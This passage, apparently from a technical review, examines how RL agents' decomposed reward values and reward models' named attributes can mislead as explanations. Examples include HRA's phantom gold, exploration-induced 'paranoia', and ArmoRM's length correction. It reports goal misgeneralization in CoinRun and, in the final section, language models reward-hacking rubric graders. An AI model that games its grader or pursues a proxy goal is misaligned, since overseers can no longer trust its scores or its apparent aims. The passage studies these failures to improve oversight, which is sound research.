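| drSARSA, with 10% random actions | 0.34 | 14.33 | 14.67 | Takes the treasure |
| drQ | 0 | 14.85 | 14.85 | Takes the treasure |

The HRA agent's RDX for waiting over taking the treasure is +9.9 for gold and −0.15 for treasure. These sum to 9.75, the difference between its two totals, so checking the sum does not expose the problem. The short explanation is that the agent waits for the sake of the gold. This is faithful to the agent's choice, since the 9.9 did lead it to wait, but false as a prediction, because this agent will never take the gold. For an agent that always waits, the true value of waiting is zero in both categories.

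*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives the general version of this example. With prizes r₁ and r₂, the agent waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than either prize alone, which here means whenever γ is above 0.6. This happens because HRA adds up each category's maximum, when it should take the maximum of the sum. The two differ only if the categories disagree about the best next action. Random tie-breaking doesn't help, because the agent clearly prefers waiting.

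The same thing happened in their game Pac-Boy, in which the player collects fruit worth 1 point each in a maze and loses 10 points when a ghost touches it. With γ = 0.9 and a separate learner for each possible fruit location, the HRA-style player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly. But lowering γ makes an agent short-sighted, and the γ = 0.4 player did worse than a drQ-style one when the researchers added random noise to the rewards.

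### When the split changes the agent

Merging gold and treasure into one category fixes the HRA agent, because HRA with a single category is ordinary Q-learning. Splitting every reward equally between the two categories also fixes it. The treasure then ranks first in both categories, and waiting is worth 7.425 + 7.425 = 14.85. The agent behaves well, but its chart is uninformative because both categories always have the same values.

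The way a designer divides an HRA agent's reward can therefore change how the agent behaves, unlike in the earlier examples of merged and overlapping categories, where the robot took the same routes under every division. If the designer uses a finer split to get a more detailed explanation, they may end up explaining an agent that behaves differently from the original.

With drQ this can't happen, at least when the agent stores its values in a table. Write a⁺ for the next action with the highest total. Adding up the targets for all categories gives

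Σ_c [r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)] = r + γQ(s′, a⁺) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all next actions a′. This is the ordinary Q-learning target for the total reward, and the categories have dropped out of it. Two drQ agents with different splits, the same starting totals and the same experience will therefore have the same total Q-values at every step.

Van Seijen and colleagues knew that HRA generally doesn't lead to the best policy, but they accepted a good one in exchange for values that are easier to learn. This is reasonable if the aim is a high score. Laroche and colleagues found some evidence that such values are easier to learn. On a small fruit-collecting grid, a neural network could learn HRA-style values from 1,000 examples more easily than the values of the best policy.

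In van Seijen and colleagues' fruit task, HRA did best with a different update, which averages over all next actions as if the agent moved at random. The category values then add up to the correct total for a random agent. In the gold-and-treasure example, waiting would be worth about 4.9 in gold and 7.4 in treasure, so the agent would correctly take the treasure. But the chart would still show gold the agent would never collect.

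### Phantom gold in Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three rules in Cliffworld, the grid world whose categories are cliff, gold, monster and treasure. The agent moves north, south, east or west, and a move into the edge of the grid has no effect. Reaching a cliff, a monster or treasure ends the episode, but reaching gold does not. The best policy is to go around and along a range of cliffs to the full treasure chest.

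Because the grid is small, the researchers could calculate exactly how much reward the agent would earn in each category by following its current policy without random exploration. They did this at each stage of training and measured the average gap between these exact values and the learned ones. For drQ and drSARSA, the gap shrank almost to zero, and both agents learned the best policy. For HRA, the gap stayed large, and the agent failed at the task.

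The category values helped the researchers find out why. In a cell directly below a treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right into the edge of the grid, staying in the cell until the episode ended. Its treasure values were much like those of the other agents, but it also predicted extra gold for each of the three moves that didn't end the episode. HRA had calculated the gold value as though the agent would next go to the gold in the cliffs, and the treasure value as though it would go up to the treasure. An agent could conceivably collect both, since collecting gold doesn't end an episode here.

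So the chart helped reveal a fault in the agent, even though its gold predictions were wrong. A user who believed those predictions would have concluded that the agent was on its way to the gold.

The values drSARSA learns describe an agent that sometimes moves at random, and Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that this can make explanations misleading. The Cliffworld experiment is less informative about this problem because drSARSA's values there were close to drQ's. A game with friendly units gives much clearer evidence of it.

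### The "paranoia" bug

Anderson and colleagues trained the agent in their strategy game with drSARSA. During training it chose a random target on 90% of turns at first, falling to 10%. After 30,000 games it played well and appeared never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Yet its bars for damage to friendly units were often strongly negative, even for attacks on enemies.

The researchers called this paranoia and traced it to the learning rule. During training, the agent explored and sometimes attacked friends by accident, so its category values included the penalties for future accidents. Once trained, it no longer explored, so it would never have those accidents.

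Suppose that one of the four targets is always friendly, that attacking it loses 100 points, and that the agent picks a random target on 10% of turns. It then hits the friendly unit by accident on 2.5% of turns. If the game never ends, their discount factor of 0.9 gives all future turns a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The expected loss from these later accidents is 100 × 0.025 × 9 = 22.5 points. The bar for damage to friends therefore shows −22.5 for each of the three attacks on enemies and −122.5 for attacking the friend, when it should show 0 and −100.

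If the error is the same for every action, it cancels in the RDX, so comparing two actions is safer than reading one action's bars. It doesn't cancel if one action is more likely to end the game, because that action also avoids the later accidents. In the example, an action that ended the game at once would appear 22.5 points better than the others at protecting friends. The error could then change the trained agent's choices as well as its chart. One participant wrote that the agent came to see its own destruction as worth points because it gave so much weight to possible damage to its allies. This kind of error would have that effect, but the study didn't test whether exploration was the cause.

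Only 8 of the 124 participants noticed the agent's paranoia, and all 8 had seen the reward bars. One thought the agent was afraid of meeting a map with four friendly forts. This was a sensible reading of the chart, but the participant could not have learned from it that the penalties came from exploration.

Training with less exploration is only a partial solution. As Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, an RDX also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent learns those values only by trying the actions.

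### What the drQ theorem guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues state a theorem that under drQ every category value converges, with probability 1, to its correct value for the best policy. As is usual for Q-learning, this requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often and to shrink its updates at a suitable rate. They outline the proof and leave the full version to a longer paper.

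The total is easier to handle because it follows ordinary Q-learning, which existing proofs cover. The category values are harder because the action with the highest total keeps changing early in training, and each change also alters what the category values should predict. The researchers show that after a finite number of updates, every further update brings the category values closer to their correct values on average. Roughly, once the best actions have settled, each category value only has to predict rewards under a fixed policy.

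The theorem refers to "the optimal policy" as if there were only one, but when actions tie there can be several. Suppose the gold were also worth 15 points. Waiting would be worth 14.85 in total whichever prize the agent took next, and the whole amount would count under that prize. If the agent broke the tie at random at each update, the gold and treasure values would each hover around 7.4, which describes neither plan. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a related problem in agents that learn a separate value for each of several objectives. Random tie-breaking and frequent changes of the preferred action disrupted learning even in tabular agents and deterministic environments. Ties don't affect a drQ agent's total, since tied actions have equal totals, but they can change the bars for each category.

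The theorem also assumes that every category's value can depend on the full state. Laroche and colleagues, who had proposed the same update under the name "empathic", proved that its total converges to the best policy under this condition. If the gold value depends only on the position of the gold, it can't reflect that the agent will go for the treasure instead. Designs that show each category only part of the state often learn faster, but they lose the guarantee. However, Laroche and colleagues never saw the method fail to converge in their experiments.

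The theorem also does not cover neural networks, which most agents need because they have far too many states for a table. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe a network version of drQ, called drDQN, which did well in Cliffworld. But the networks there were linear, with a separate input for each grid position, so they could store values much as a table does. The result is therefore little evidence of how drDQN would perform with large networks.

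Networks can also produce impossible values. In some HRA agents, Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for categories that contain only penalties. The optimiser, which adjusts the network's weights, had allowed small positive errors early in training, and later updates made them larger. MacGlashan and colleagues, who used a sound update rule, also saw positive predictions for a crash penalty. When they forced these predictions to stay negative, the chart became easier to read but the agent learned just as well, so the error could not have been detected from its score.

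### Bars from separately updated categories

Septon and colleagues used HRA for their highway and Pacman agents. They write that the update uses each category's output individually, citing van Seijen and colleagues for the design. Three years earlier, Juozapaitis and colleagues had warned that HRA values don't describe the agent's own policy, in a paper that Septon and colleagues also cite.

Their bars therefore show how much reward the agent could collect in a category if it pursued only that category after its next action. For example, their "Dazed and Confused" driver earned 8 points for changing lanes and 5 for being in the right-most lane. If it switches between the two right-hand lanes at every step, it earns 8 points per step for lane changes and an average of 2.5 for the right-most lane. HRA would value the right-most lane as though the car stayed there and earned 5 points per step,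 so that bar would be twice as long as it should be.

For penalties, the error is an underestimate. Pacman's "dying" value is calculated as if, after the next move, Pacman will do whatever best keeps it alive. The actual agent might chase pills past a ghost instead, so the bar could make a risky move look safe.

The agent acts on the sum of these values, but the values don't predict what it will earn. Septon and colleagues checked whether splitting the reward harmed learning, and found that a highway agent with HRA earned about as much in total as one without it. This suggests that this agent wasn't stuck like the one in the gold-and-treasure example. But an agent can score well with inaccurate category values, and the researchers didn't compare the bars with the rewards the agents went on to collect in each category.

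Their main result may well hold, because they asked participants which rewards each agent preferred, and in the lane example the larger reward still has the longer bar. It would be riskier to use the same bars to predict how often the car will be in the right-most lane.

### Newer learning methods

Later methods mostly keep the principle behind drQ, that every category must use the same next action. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* presents the updates of HRA and *RD2* together, with *RD2* using the next action that has the highest total value. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) averages over the agent's possible next actions and stresses that their probabilities must come from the total Q-value. A review, *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), still presents drQ as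 the way to get explanations from a split reward.

drQ has to compare every possible action, which isn't practical for a robot that can set each motor to any strength. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic, a method in which one network chooses actions and others estimate their value. In their version, SAC-D, every category value uses the same next action, drawn from the agent's one policy.

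Even so, a simpler version of SAC-D made the reverse of HRA's mistake. Soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. The simpler version took the lower value in each category separately. Suppose one network predicts 10 for gold and 2 for treasure, and the other predicts 4 and 9. The lower total is 12, but the lower values in each category add up to 4 + 2 = 6, which is far too low. This version did significantly worse than ordinary soft actor-critic across eight tasks. SAC-D instead takes all its category values from whichever network has the lower total.

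With neural networks, a split can affect the agent even if the update rule is right, because learning several values at once is a different problem from learning one. In experiments that kept the total reward the same throughout, SAC-D did worse than every other method tested on one task with a simulated walking robot. After the researchers added a technique for handling conflicts between the categories' updates, SAC-D slightly outperformed ordinary soft actor-critic overall and did much better on a difficult obstacle course.

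*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) splits an agent's value into one part for each goal in a sequence. It cites Juozapaitis and colleagues as showing that such sums remain valid when the agent learns from experience gathered under another policy. The sum is exact for any fixed policy, but the convergence proof applies to values stored in tables, and this method uses neural networks.

A designer can leave the agent unchanged by training it on the total reward and then learning the category values for its finished policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* takes this approach, predicting rewards under a given policy. The drawback is that the agent didn't use these values to choose its actions. If the delivery robot avoids route B because it wrongly predicts collisions there, accurate category values would show that route B is safe and leave the robot's choice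 unexplained. If the robot instead chose routes by adding up its category values, those values would include the mistaken prediction that made it choose route A.

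## What correct category values leave out about the agent's goal

An agent that chooses by adding up its category values seems to supply its own explanation. The argument has three steps:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest sum of category values.
2. The chart shows those values.
3. So the chart shows why the agent took that action.

Septon and colleagues rely on this kind of argument when they prefer reward decomposition to saliency maps.

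### How far the argument goes

The first step is true of drQ and HRA agents but false of actor-critic agents such as SAC-D. In actor-critic training, value estimates from one network, the critic, are used to improve another, the actor, but the trained actor chooses actions without those estimates. So even perfect category values would describe an action's consequences, not the calculation that selected it.

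The second step doesn't account for the category names in a chart. The designer chooses these names, while the numbers come from the agent. If the designer renamed "collisions" to "category 3", every explanation would change, but the agent would still make the same choices. The argument therefore supports the claim that the agent maximised this sum, but not the claim that a label names what the agent pursues.

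The definition of a category value leads to the same conclusion, because the value depends only on the environment, the rewards in that category and the policy. If two robots make the same choices everywhere in the training building, their correct category values there are the same, even if one has learned to avoid collisions and the other to avoid narrow corridors.

### Which features produced the value

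Lu and colleagues object that a category value is a single number, which doesn't show which parts of the state the agent used to estimate it. If the delivery robot predicts −6 for collisions on route B, it may have detected a worker there, or it may be reacting to a yellow floor marking that was common in the corridors where it used to crash. A manager who wants the robot to use route B needs to know the cause to decide whether to move the worker or repaint the floor.

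Lu and colleagues' masks only partly fill this gap. The masks from R-Mask show what predicts the reward, but the agent may be using something else. The masks from Q-Mask limit what the agent can use, so if one of them hides the worker, that rules out the first explanation.

Highlighted features are weak evidence on their own. Lu and colleagues cite a test on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Saliency maps highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, suggesting that agents had learned to aim at tunnels. When researchers mirrored the bricks near the tunnel, the highlighting disappeared, which counts against that interpretation. A designer can test the robot similarly by removing the floor marking, leaving the worker in place and checking whether the collision value changes.

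### When the reward will arrive

A category value also adds together rewards from different times. With γ = 0.9, these two plans have the same value for parcels:

| Plan | Expected reward one step from now | Expected reward two steps from now | Category value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain delivery worth 10, two steps from now | 0 | 10 | 8.1 |
| A 90% chance of a delivery worth 10, one step from now | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |

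*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* keeps the time steps apart. Write O_(h,c)(s, a) for the average reward in category c that the agent will receive h steps after taking action a. The category value is then

Q_c(s, a) = Σ_h γʰ O_(h,c)(s, a), for h = 0, 1, 2, …

The method learns each O_(h,c) separately, up to a limit of H steps. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the discounted rewards beyond that limit add up to at most γᴴ / (1 − γ) in absolute value. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.22 for H = 20 and 0.15 for H = 40.

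The method can also predict the probability of an event at each step. This helps with the second plan, because an expected reward of 9 could also mean a certain delivery worth 9. The predicted probability that the robot delivers a parcel one step from now would be 0.9 for the second plan and 1 for the certain delivery. Because the method learns predictions for actions the agent rejects, a user can compare two routes step by step and see, for example, that they deliver equally valuable parcels at different times.

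These predictions are still averages. If the robot delivers a parcel after three steps when a door is open and after seven when it is closed, the chart shows expected reward at both times but doesn't show that only one delivery will happen.

### Which plan the action belongs to

Suppose the robot is midway between two parcels it has to collect, with a spill on the left. It moves one step to the right, and its bar for collisions is small. It may be about to fetch the right-hand parcel, or it may be steering around something before it turns left. The small bar could mean that the robot has a safe way past the spill, or that it never learned that spills are dangerous.

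Hierarchical reinforcement learning can make the plan explicit. A higher-level policy selects an intermediate goal, such as "go to shelf 12", and a lower-level policy chooses the steps that lead there. If the lower level has its own category values, the explanation can show the intermediate goal next to the bars. The same step can have quite different values under different goals. Moving right might be worth −0.1 for collisions if the robot is going to the right-hand parcel, and −2 if it will turn back through the spill. If the explanation left out the goal, a reader who saw −2 for a step away from the spill would probably think the value was a mistake.

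One drawback of intermediate goals is that the designer has to choose what can count as one and then train a different kind of agent. An intermediate goal also can't show whether the robot has learned about spills, and it shows where the robot is going but not why. The robot may be going to shelf 12 because it has detected a parcel there, or because there was always a parcel on shelf 12 in training.

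### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created this last ambiguity in CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. They trained an actor-critic agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. In every level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

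The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dealt with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin.

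Most of this would not show in the success rate alone. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a simple script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues also show the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

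"Goal" here describes behaviour. In Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, an agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the test and its path is more probable for an agent pursuing a reward than for one following an arbitrary rule. They checked this definition on a small grid, using paths they had constructed themselves. A path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that mostly wandered at random had a probability of 0.07.

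More than one proxy goal can fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. But the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. A chart of such a critic's values would be misleading even about the proxy the actor follows.

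Another agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. During training, "line" and "yellow object" would have been equally accurate names for the reward category.

### What a "coin" bar would show

Langosco and colleagues didn't train a reward-decomposition agent, so the following is an inference. Suppose an agent chooses by its category values and has learned to run right. The coin is the only reward, so "coin" is the only category. In a training level with the coin 100 steps to the right, using the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, moving right is worth 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.05. Stepping left first delays the coin by two steps and is worth 10 × 0.999¹⁰² = 9.03.

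Suppose the coin is now on a ledge that the agent has already passed, more than one step behind it. If the agent's estimates depend on its distance from the end of the level, they won't change. But the agent will run to the wall and stay there, so it will never get the coin.

| "Coin" values | Move right | Move left | RDX for moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level, estimated and correct | 9.05 | 9.03 | +0.02 |
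| Test level, the agent's estimates | 9.05 | 9.03 | +0.02 |
| Test level, correct values | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the test level, the chart of the agent's estimates suggests that it moves right to get the coin. The estimates do explain how it chose, but it never receives the reward they predict. The correct values don't help either, because they are zero for both actions and give no reason to prefer one. Neither chart has a bar for the end of the level, because getting there brings no reward.

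CoinRun provides some direct evidence for the second row. The coin is the only reward in CoinRun, so the critic's estimate is a "coin" value, though for a state rather than an action. Langosco and colleagues compared this estimate across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. A bar labelled "coin" would therefore have been about the same length with or without a coin on the screen.

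A designer could compare the predicted 9.05 with the reward the agent receives in the test level and notice that something is wrong. The mismatch wouldn't identify the proxy, since many other errors could cause it. The training levels have no such mismatch.

### Why training allows a proxy goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines when a level distinguishes a proxy goal from the true goal. In its example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is "C-distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return for the true goal.

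They prove that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy if distinguishing levels are rare enough. For example, suppose that returns range from 0 to 1, that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and that training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so training can stop with this behavior in place. If 90% of the levels it meets later are distinguishing with C = 0.5, it can lose more than 0.45 on average.

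The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within one corner region of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A designer therefore can't assume that a few exceptions in training will prevent the problem.

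Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If a mouse goes to the corner instead of the cheese, those are the levels with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the problem. In their experiments, existing versions did better than training on randomly drawn levels, though they sometimes failed. The method requires that the designer can generate such levels and that the reward function is correct in them.

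### Rewarded, measured and unmeasured proxies

Changing the reward categories often can't reveal a proxy goal, though the problem may look like another case of badly chosen categories. In Lunar Lander, a split could show that the agent was acting on shaping rewards for velocity and distance, because the reward function included them. CoinRun gives no reward for moving right, so no division of the coin's 10 points will produce a bar for that movement.

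A designer could still divide those points into "coin at the right-hand end" and "coin elsewhere". The second bar would be zero throughout training. The designer could take this as a warning that training had never separated the coin from the end of the level, although it wouldn't show what the agent had learned.

Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game is a less extreme case. The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The trained agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Keys earn no reward themselves, so their benefit would appear in the "chests" category.

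Here the designer could measure the proxy without rewarding it, because temporal policy decomposition can predict any numerical outcome, including the number of keys the agent picks up. A high prediction means little in training, where every key opens a chest. In the test levels, a prediction that the agent will collect more keys than there are chests left would be a reason to suspect that it is pursuing keys rather than chests.

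Measuring the two outcomes works only if the data separate them. In the CoinRun training levels, the agent reaches the coin and the end of the level at almost the same moment. A network that learned to predict both from those levels could make the same mistake about both. The designer would first have to think of measuring "reaches the right-hand end", and then collect data from levels where the coin is elsewhere.

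Armstrong and colleagues tried to automate that last step. Their algorithm compared images from 50 new levels with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A person could choose between them by looking at a typical picture for each. After further training on the coin candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary. Even so, showing people competing candidates seems more useful for finding a proxy than showing them a single bar already labelled "coin".

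### Can people identify the goal from an explanation?

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a test in which researchers train agents on different reward functions, including some that seem irrational to people, and ask users what each agent is trying to achieve.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether 100 people could identify the goals of four Ms. Pacman agents from explanations of the agents' decisions. The researchers had rewarded one agent for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life quickly. Participants chose among these four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

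| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and a chart of the expected reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The reward forecast gives some evidence of what timing adds when the rewards have no category names. It helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. Only that agent had negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the sign. For the other three, accuracy was close to chance. Participants were often overconfident, and how well they thought they understood an explanation was unrelated to their accuracy.

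Towers and colleagues didn't test charts of reward categories. Participants might do very well with such a chart simply because the answer is obvious if the only bar is labelled "dots". The test also counts the training reward as the correct answer, so a participant who correctly noticed that the dot-eating agent had learned some proxy would have no way to say so. To find out whether explanations reveal proxy goals, researchers would need agents whose proxies they already know from behaviour, like the CoinRun agent.

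*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a small case in which an explanation did expose the problem. An agent was trained on a grid with the goal always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. Its policy was a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read. The researchers could tell from the tree that the agent had learned to solve that particular grid without learning the general goal. When they then moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Unlike a category value, the tree shows which features determine the action, but a tree that could play CoinRun from screen images would probably be too large to read.

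## Named reward attributes in language-model training

Language models also learn from rewards, which developers often build from parts that already have names. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, but some give separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Some developers instead use a rubric, a checklist for each question that another language model (the grader) marks item by item. People can read attribute scores or rubric marks as reasons why one answer beat another, for example that it was more correct.

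Attribute scores differ from an agent's category values in two ways. A category value predicts the reward that will follow an action, whereas an attribute score usually rates a whole answer that the model has already written. A drQ agent also chooses actions by adding up its category values, but a language model picks each word from its learned probabilities without using the attribute scores, which come from the reward model or grader. A chart of attribute scores can therefore explain why an answer earned a high reward, but not why the model wrote it. The model may have learned a proxy goal that is not among the named attributes.

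### ArmoRM, step by step

The case for named attributes is that they can expose a trade-off that a single score conceals. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, imagine a reward model whose high score for an answer is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. The total doesn't show this, but the breakdown does, and a developer could then change the weights. They built a reward model of this kind, ArmoRM, which works as follows:

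1. **Ratings.** The researchers combined eight datasets with 19 rated attributes and rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1. They kept similar attributes separate if different judges had rated them. Two of the 19 are therefore called "helpfulness", one rated by people and one by GPT-4.
2. **Prediction.** A language model with 8 billion parameters converts the question and answer into a list of numbers. A linear layer turns these into 19 predicted ratings, r_i.
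3. **Length correction.** Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each: r_i′ = r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity. The researchers chose each λ_i so that the corrected rating had zero correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset.
4. **Weighting.** A small "gating" network reads only the question and gives each attribute a weight g_i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should get a large weight for a dangerous request and a small one for a maths problem.
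5. **Total.** The final score is Σ_i g_i × r_i′.

Two answers to the same question are scored with the same weights, so the difference between their scores splits exactly into one entry per attribute, as in an RDX. But the length correction affects what those entries mean. Suppose a long answer gets 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.7 for correctness and 0.9 for verbosity, and a short one gets 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and λ = 0.4, and correctness has a weight of 0.4 and λ = 0.2, the short answer wins by 0.10. This margin can be split into entries in two ways.

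| Where the length correction goes | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside each attribute, as in ArmoRM | +0.06 | +0.04 | 0 | +0.10 |
| In a bar of its own | −0.06 | 0 | +0.16 | +0.10 |

The short answer won only because it was shorter. It was rated lower than the other answer for helpfulness and the same for correctness, but the first row makes it look more helpful and more correct. As with the highway crash penalty, a penalty has been spread over categories with other names. Anyone who has the original ratings and the λ values can draw the second chart, which would show a preference about length.

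ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. The single-score model it was built on scored 83.6. Named attributes therefore needn't make a reward model less accurate, although ArmoRM also had extra training data. Other researchers have since used ArmoRM's scores for pairs of attributes, such as honesty and safety, as training objectives (*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, 2025).

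### Attributes that move together

Attributes with different names can measure nearly the same thing. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of 21,362 answers, each rated by at least three people from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. The table shows how closely ratings on the other four followed helpfulness ratings in this dataset and in the earlier *HelpSteer* (2023). The last column shows how well annotators agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

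| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Annotator agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.943, so they share about 89% of their variance. The published averages and spreads imply that the two ratings of an answer typically differ by only about 0.4 points. If a chart shows a long bar for each, the bars are therefore closer to one reason than two, as with the lunar lander's left and right legs. Shifting a reward model's weight from one attribute to the other can also make the chart look quite different with little effect on the model's rankings.

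An attribute can also look important only because it correlates with another. In the first dataset, coherence had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. But correctness alone accounted for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of its 0.8525 correlation), and all the attributes together accounted for 73.0%. If the 73.0% comes from an ordinary linear fit, coherence and the other attributes added almost nothing once correctness was known.

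The correlations also depend on which answers people rated. Coherence became a weaker predictor in HelpSteer2, probably because stronger models had written the answers and nearly all of them were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4. The 0.06 correlation for verbosity describes only the answers in the dataset. A model that learns to exploit a reward may write much longer ones, so the low correlation doesn't show that length is harmless.

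Some attributes conflict. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) fitted separate reward weights to different kinds of test question and found a correlation of −0.46 between the weights for "scientific rigor" and those for "chat". *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes that attribute scores taken together rise with overall preference. This is reasonable on average, but the score for any one attribute may not rise with preference.

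How a named attribute is measured also matters. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the attributes people said were important with the answers they rated highly. When the researchers measured attributes by features of the text, stated priorities had no relation to the ratings (a coefficient of 0.00). When they measured attributes with the same names by other participants' impressions of how strong each model was on them, the coefficient was 0.85.

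### Exact contributions that aren't causes

An attribute's share of ArmoRM's score is calculated in the last step, so it doesn't show which earlier parts of the network produced the score. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined a similar exact sum inside ArmoRM and Skywork, a single-score reward model.

Each model has 32 layers with two components per layer, and each component adds its output to a running total. The reward is a linear function of the final total, so it splits exactly into contributions from the 64 components, plus one from the input and a constant. Linear attribution ranks components by the size of their contributions. Causal patching instead replaces one component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected answer, reruns the network and measures how much the reward changes.

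If large contributions identified the components that matter most, the two rankings would be similar. They weren't:

| Type of answer pair | Rank correlation, Skywork | Rank correlation, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, a component in the last layer had the largest contribution, 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching a component in the first layer changed the reward by 30.31, although its contribution was unremarkable. Nadaf suggests that other parts of the network can make up for a change to a late component, whereas everything downstream of an early component depends on it.

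The sample for this comparison is small, with only one answer pair per row, although the study used about 695 pairs per model for some other analyses. ArmoRM's average is also close to zero, so a negative relationship is mainly a finding about Skywork. The components are parts of a network, not named attributes, so the result doesn't show that ArmoRM's "helpfulness" bar is wrong. It does show that parts can add up exactly to a reward even when their sizes are little help in predicting what would happen if someone changed them.

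### What models did with rubric items

Rubrics make the parts much more specific. An item might be "states that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". The grader marks each item k as met (s_k = 1) or not (s_k = 0), and the usual reward is the weighted share of items met:

reward = Σ_k w_k s_k / Σ_k w_k

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on medical and science questions with rubric-based rewards. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check the rubric items that the grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of these items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

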